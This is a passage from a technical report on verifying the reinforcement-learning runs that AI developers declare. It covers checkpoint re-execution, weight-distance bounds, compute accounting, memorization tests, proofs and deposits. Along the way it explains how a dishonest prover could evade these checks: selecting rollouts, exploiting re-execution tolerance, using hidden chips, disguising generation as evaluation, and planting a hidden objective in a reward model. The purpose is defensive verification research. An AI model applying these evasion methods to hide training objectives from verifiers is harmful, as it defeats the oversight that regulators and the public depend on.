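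Human ratings can't be replayed, since a second person may honestly disagree with the first. The raters could sign their ratings to stop the prover from altering them later, but the prover could have hired raters who would do as it asked. The verifier could have its own raters repeat a sample and compare. Suppose independent raters, asked which of two texts is better, agree 75% of the time. Over 1,000 repeated comparisons, the measured rate has a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points. If the prover reverses 4% of the ratings, the expected agreement falls only to 73%, and the verifier would have trouble distinguishing this from chance variation.

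## Checking the weights across the whole run

Checks on tasks, texts and rewards establish what went into an update. The verifier also has to confirm that the update took place as stated, and that nothing else changed the weights between the first and last checkpoints.

### From committed rollouts to the next checkpoint

The verifier re-executes a training step using the rollouts the prover committed to and the advantages it has recomputed itself, then compares the result with the next published checkpoint. The prover can't replace a checkpoint later because the noise for the following batch depends on the checkpoint's hash, so the later rollouts would no longer match.

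The verifier also has to check the optimizer's running averages of past gradients. Otherwise, the prover could report false averages that move the weights in a direction no rollout supports. *OVIG* compares these averages during re-execution but treats attacks on them as out of scope.

The last checkpoint also has to be the model that the developer releases. Otherwise, the developer could submit a flawless transcript for a different model. OVIG compares the start of the chain with the declared starting model and the end with the returned model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests a similar rule, under which any model in large-scale use would need a declared training history.

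Suppose the run has 1,000 steps and the verifier re-executes 100 of them, chosen at random after the prover has published everything. A single false step has a 90% chance of going unchecked, but the chance that 50 false steps all go unchecked is less than 1%. A dishonest prover therefore wants as few false steps as possible, and the minimum depends on how far it has to move the weights.

### How far a run can travel

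Consider a developer that has secretly trained a model on forbidden data and wants its declared run to end at exactly that model's weights. If the longest step in the transcript has length $r$, then $S$ steps cannot end further than $S \cdot r$ from the start:

$$\lVert W_S - W_0\rVert \le \sum_{t=1}^{S} \lVert W_t - W_{t-1}\rVert \le S\,r$$

The verifier can measure these lengths by subtracting neighbouring checkpoints, without re-executing anything. If the secret model is further away than $S \cdot r$, no transcript with those steps can reach it.

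A similar limit applies to each weight separately. Many developers use Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's average gradient by its typical size, so each step usually moves a weight by at most about the learning rate. With a learning rate of one millionth and 1,000 steps, a weight can move by about 0.001 in total. Those steps would not reach a secret model in which some weight differs from its starting value by 0.01.

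On its own, the bound is easy to satisfy, because honest training doesn't move the weights in a straight line. If the steps of a secret run pointed in unrelated directions, 10,000 of them would take the weights only about 100 step lengths from the start. Real steps point in partly similar directions, so a real run would go somewhat further. A declared run of 1,000 steps could still cover 100 step lengths by taking 100 steps straight towards the secret model.

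But the prover would have to account for those 100 steps. If it invented them, they would make up a tenth of the transcript, and an audit that re-executed 100 random steps would miss them all less than once in 30,000 times. If it produced them with selected rollouts, progress would be slow. In the simple model with a million independent directions, keeping the best of 100 candidates pushes an update towards a target by only about 2.5% of the step's length. After 1,000 steps, the weights would have moved 25 step lengths towards the secret model and drifted about 32 in random directions, leaving them about 80 step lengths from it.

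This estimate depends heavily on how many directions the rollouts vary in. With 10,000 directions instead of a million, the push would be about a quarter of each step, and 1,000 steps would be more than enough to cover the distance. Even then, the prover would have to cancel the random drift to arrive at exactly the right weights.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests checking that most gradients in a run are not highly similar to one another, which would expose a run that moves straight toward a target. A 2.5% push toward the target would be hard to detect this way, because it changes the cosine similarity between two updates by less than 0.001.

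The tolerance in re-execution gives the prover another way to move the weights. If the verifier accepts an error of 1% of each step's length, the prover can add an error of that size in the same direction at every step, which moves the weights by ten step lengths over 1,000 steps. With a tolerance of 0.01%, the total is a tenth of one step length.

*OVIG* tested how much an attacker can gain in this way on ordinary training data. The attacker mixed the normal gradient with one that pushed the model towards a chosen wrong prediction, and made the second gradient as strong as the check allowed. One check limited the distance between the reported and recomputed weights. Under this check, no attack on Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, succeeded when the verifier compared the weights after every step, but 31% succeeded with 400 steps between comparisons, and all succeeded with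 2,000. On an image classifier, 60% succeeded even when the verifier compared the weights after every step.

OVIG's check compares gradients instead of weights. It uses the whole spread of differences across the gradient's entries, so averaging can't mask a large change in a few entries. No attack passed it at any spacing in the project's own tests.

A limit on distance doesn't limit behaviour to the same extent, because a small change in the weights can alter particular answers. In another OVIG experiment, the attacker changed ten chosen predictions in each of two models, while the models' overall accuracy moved by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A developer who wants the secret model's behaviour but not its exact weights may need to move the weights a much shorter distance.

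### Accounting for the chips

Selecting among rollouts requires generating extra ones, so the verifier can bound it by establishing how many tokens the prover's chips could have generated. Suppose the known chips could have produced 10 billion tokens during the run, and the transcript declares 4 billion. Even if the prover used all the remaining capacity for extra candidates, it could have chosen each rollout from at most 2.5 candidates on average. Keeping the best of 100 throughout would have taken 400 billion tokens.

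This limit still leaves the prover considerable room, and the effect depends on how the prover uses the extra 6 billion tokens. The table is based on the earlier model of selection, in which $z$ is a rollout's contribution in the chosen direction.

| Use of the extra tokens | Average $z$ of the kept rollouts | Shift of a 100-rollout batch, in honest standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Two candidates for half the places, three for the other half | 0.71 | 7.1 |
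| Sixteen candidates for one place in ten, none extra for the rest | 0.18 | 1.8 |
| Sixteen openings for every place, each a tenth of a rollout long | up to 1.77 | up to 17.7 |

Spreading the candidates evenly works better than concentrating them, because each additional candidate for the same place adds less than the one before. The last row shows a weakness in the limit of 2.5, which counts complete rollouts. A prover can generate only the opening of each candidate, choose the best, and finish that one. If the feature it wants appears at the start, as a greeting does, the prover can choose among 16 candidates with the same chips.

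At 5,000 tokens per rollout, the extra tokens also provide 1.2 million candidate rollouts, enough to find about 120 examples of a behaviour that the policy shows once in 10,000 rollouts.

The limit is only as accurate as the estimate of what the chips could do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes three ways to estimate the computing power used. Inspectors can count the hours the chips were active and assume the developer ran them efficiently. They can infer the number of operations from the chips' power draw. Or they can check whether the pattern of power use over time matches the declared work.

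Each leaves a margin of error. In 1,000 chip-hours, a developer can generate 10 billion tokens at 2,800 tokens per second, or 15 billion at 4,200, which raises the limit from 2.5 candidates to 3.75. An honest developer whose slow software generates 1,100 tokens per second would need all 1,000 hours to write its 4 billion tokens. Inspectors who counted only hours could not tell it from a faster developer that had secretly generated another 6 billion. The study suggests that inspectors could help developers run their chips as efficiently as the estimate assumes.

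A developer can also disguise the extra generation as declared work. For example, it could run each checkpoint on the training tasks, call this an evaluation, and choose its rollouts from the results. According to the study, accounting limits spoofing only if none of the declared work is preparation for a spoof, and a developer could also declare computations it never ran and use the time for something else.

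The calculation assumes that the inspectors know about every chip. Hidden chips that could generate another 6 billion tokens would raise the limit from 2.5 to 4. The study treats the search for hidden data centres as a separate task that relies on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence, supplemented by satellite images. But it covers the use of thousands of chips for months, and mild selection needs far less. At 2,800 tokens per second per chip, generating an extra 10% on top of the declared 4 billion tokens takes about 40 chip-hours, or five hours on an eight-chip server. The hidden server would need every new checkpoint, but Miahi and Belilovsky's method of sending only the changed weights makes those files small.

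Accounting gives no protection against rollouts that a person or a small model wrote, because they take less computing power than honest ones.

### Whether the model remembers its rollouts

In pretraining, as the GPT-2 experiments showed, a model briefly remembers the text it has just trained on. Choi and colleagues turned this into a test cheap enough to run on every segment. Reinforcement learning complicates the test because an update makes some rollouts more likely and others less likely. With $s(x)$ for a rollout's score, as before, the log-probability of rollout $x_i$ changes in one plain gradient step by about

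$$\Delta \log \pi(x_i) \approx \eta \sum_j A_j\, s(x_j)\cdot s(x_i)$$

The rollout's own term, where $j = i$, is $\eta A_i \lVert s(x_i)\rVert^2$, which has the same sign as its advantage. After the step in the multiplication example, the rollout that reached 408 should have become more likely, and the three wrong ones less likely. Averaging the four changes would largely hide this, because the advantages add up to zero. The verifier should check whether the changes in likelihood follow the advantages. This test comes from the update formula, and it needs an experiment before anyone relies on it.

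Researchers disagree about how much a model remembers from reinforcement learning. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (2024) trained a reward model on particular examples, then tested whether a policy trained against it would reproduce them. The policy very rarely did. Varying the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting model produced no demonstrable case of this.

Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026), in *Behavioral Canaries*, went further and called memorization-based audits ineffective for models trained by reinforcement learning. They studied an outside auditor who wants to know whether a company has trained on its customers' documents and who can see token probabilities but not the weights. The auditor planted random strings in the documents and later looked for raised probabilities on those strings. Given one model trained on the documents and one that wasn't,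 this test ranked them correctly 54% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

Their alternative is to plant a habit in the model, called a behavioural canary. The auditor puts a rare marker in some documents and gives feedback that rewards an odd style, such as a particular emoji string, only when the marker is present. If the company trains on these conversations with the documents included, the model becomes slightly more likely to use that style whenever it reads the marker. With canaries in 1% of the training data, the auditor detected 67% of the models trained on the conversations while wrongly flagging at most 10% of the others. This result comes from 100 models trained on one dataset, and a second dataset gave similar figures. The models had about 2 billion weights or fewer, and the signal disappeared when canaries made up less than 0.1% of the data.

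The failure of the random strings is weak evidence about rollouts, because those strings were in documents the model read, whereas reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of text the model writes. The result for the planted style is more relevant to a verifier. The reward model learned a strong preference for that style, and between 17% and 23% of the preference reached the policy. A bias a developer hides in a reward model can therefore reach the policy in a weaker form. Chen and colleagues' auditor could detect the planted preference because it had chosen both the marker and the style, but a verifier looking for a developer's hidden objective knows neither.

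Other experiments found that models do memorize training data. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) drew 100,000 samples from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning on public questions. Some reproduced a training question word for word. They did not reproduce stored reasoning, because the dataset contains none and the model generates its reasoning during training.

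Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) provide the evidence closest to the verifier's problem in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*. They trained six open models with GRPO on factual questions and collected false statements from rollouts that still ended in the right answer. Because the reward depended only on the final answer, training encouraged these false statements too. They turned each statement into a multiple-choice question and asked the model to answer it at different points in training.

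After training on a false statement, the model chose that statement 4.83 percentage points more often on average. For false statements from questions outside the training set, the rise was 0.17 points. The log-probability of the statements it had trained on also jumped at the next checkpoint and stayed higher. The effect was generally strongest on questions that few rollouts had answered correctly, which fits the GRPO formula, because it gives a lone right answer the largest advantage.

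This supports a memory test for rollouts, but Atmakuru and Goyal used only eight checkpoints after the start of the run, with many updates between each. They also looked for distinctive false statements, which may be easier to detect than ordinary correct working. A verifier would need to find the effect of a single update on a whole batch.

Even a reliable memorization test would not rule out targeted manipulation. *OVIG* tested its attack on Qwen3-4B against a version of the test, and the attack succeeded 86% of the time, the same rate as with no check. The test also would not show where the text came from, because a model memorizes a rollout that the prover wrote by hand just as it memorizes one it generated. The test can confirm that a step used a rollout, but re-execution does this more precisely. The test's main advantage is that it takes less compute, since the verifier needs only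 losses and no gradients.

*Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* tests for undeclared tasks by checking for changes in both the model's success rate and its other behaviour. Given one prompt that the run used and one that it didn't, the method ranks them correctly about 80% of the time, but it can't show who wrote the answers.

### An outline for checking data made during training

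*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes checking that the prover's way of generating data doesn't allow an attack. For the method, it refers to an appendix on validating data and code.

The appendix lists general techniques but does not apply them to rollouts. The verifier could compare word frequencies with what it expects, measure how well an existing model predicts the data, or have a capable model read the data for anything suspicious. The prover could also show where the data came from, for example by handing over the program that generated it.

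Word frequencies and another model's predictions might reveal crudely fabricated rollouts, but rollouts the prover selected are the policy's own text and would look normal. Having a model read the rollouts might reveal that most of the successful programs use one company's software, but it wouldn't easily show whether the prover or the policy was responsible.

The appendix is most precise about the training code. It would require every update to have the form

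$$W_{i+1} = W_i + u(g_1, \dots, g_i), \qquad g_i = \nabla_W L\big(f_{W_i}(X_i)\big)$$

where $f_{W_i}$ is the network with weights $W_i$, $X_i$ is the batch, and $u$ is a simple function of the gradients so far. The study suggests limiting $u$ to fewer than 10,000 characters of code. This would stop a prover from using code that overwrites the weights with stored values. But it places no condition on $X_i$, which in reinforcement learning is where the prover has its freedom. A rule for rollouts would need another equation, stating that $X_i$ is what the policy with weights $W_i$ produces from the chosen tasks and the public noise.

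The study comes close to such a rule in a footnote about workloads in general. It suggests making outputs depend on a value that the verifier supplies, for instance through the sampling seed, to show that the prover produced them after receiving that value. It doesn't connect this idea with reinforcement learning or offer a protocol or experiment for rollouts, and it lists tests for data and code designed to fool re-execution among the problems that still need research.

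### Proofs, deposits and incentives

Instead of sampling steps, a verifier could check a cryptographic proof that covers all of them. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* describes a zero-knowledge proof that a given model results from a public starting model, a declared training procedure and a committed dataset. Such a proof lets the verifier confirm the claim without seeing the private data behind it. To limit the work, the system trains only a small set of added weights and replaces some operations with approximations that are easier to prove.

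Proving one step took between 16.8 and 31.2 seconds for texts of 2,048 tokens, so proving a run of 1,000 steps would take roughly five to nine hours. The system combines the step proofs into a single proof of about 4 to 6 megabytes, which the verifier can check in less than a fifth of a second. The system's approximations slightly reduce the model's quality.

If the committed data were rollouts, such a proof would show that the updates used them correctly, but hand-written rollouts would pass too. The developer would also have to prove that the policy generated the rollouts. Proving that some random numbers would make the policy write a given text establishes almost nothing, because such numbers exist for any text to which the policy gives some probability. The proof has to use random numbers derived from the public value that appeared after the developer committed to the checkpoint.

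The extended proof would also have to cover the network's calculation for every token. *Seal, Then Sample* showed that proving even a random sample of this calculation is slow. To save time, a developer could commit to all its rollouts, then prove the generation of only a few, chosen using a later public value.

Optimistic schemes avoid most of this computation by accepting a result unless a check fails. In *OVIG*, a provider trains a model for a customer and puts down a deposit. After the provider has published its commitments, a committee reruns a random sample of the run. If a check fails, the provider loses its fee and some or all of its deposit. With a committee of five checking 5% of the run, the scheme added 14.3% to the computation needed for training alone.

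The customer fixes the dataset, random seeds and batch order before the provider starts, so the committee knows what each batch should contain. In reinforcement learning, the committee would have to get the rollouts from the provider, so it would also have to check how the provider generated them.

A deposit also works poorly against a developer with a strong motive. OVIG's formula for the deposit includes the private value $V$ that a cheat gains if nobody catches it. For a developer that receives no fee and saves no computation by cheating, the deposit $L$ has to satisfy

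$$L > \frac{(1-p)\,V}{p - q}$$

where $p$ is the chance of catching the cheat and $q$ the chance of wrongly rejecting honest work. If $p$ is 5% and $q$ is 0.5%, the deposit must be at least 21 times the value of cheating. A hidden objective worth \$100 million to the developer would call for a deposit of more than \$2.1 billion. More checks would reduce this, but only if they can detect the cheat at all. For selected rollouts, which pass re-execution, $p$ is no higher than $q$, and no deposit is large enough.

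*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also aims to make cheating unprofitable instead of impossible. Its scheme is for blockchains that reward people for training models. The prover must train with random seeds the scheme assigns, and the verifier re-executes randomly chosen stages. Cheating on more stages saves more work but makes detection more likely, so a prover who wants only the reward does best by training honestly. The verifier's share of the work shrinks as the run gets longer. The scheme also gives verifiers a reason to check even when nearly every prover is honest.

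This guarantee covers provers who cheat to save computation. It doesn't cover a developer who steers its own model, since that developer may be willing to use more computation than honest training requires. Zhao and colleagues discuss additions for attackers without a financial motive.

The assigned seeds could be useful for reinforcement learning if they also set the sampling noise, because re-executing a stage would then include generating its rollouts. Rounding can change some tokens, so the verifier would have to check the prover's text against the noise token by token before re-executing the update.
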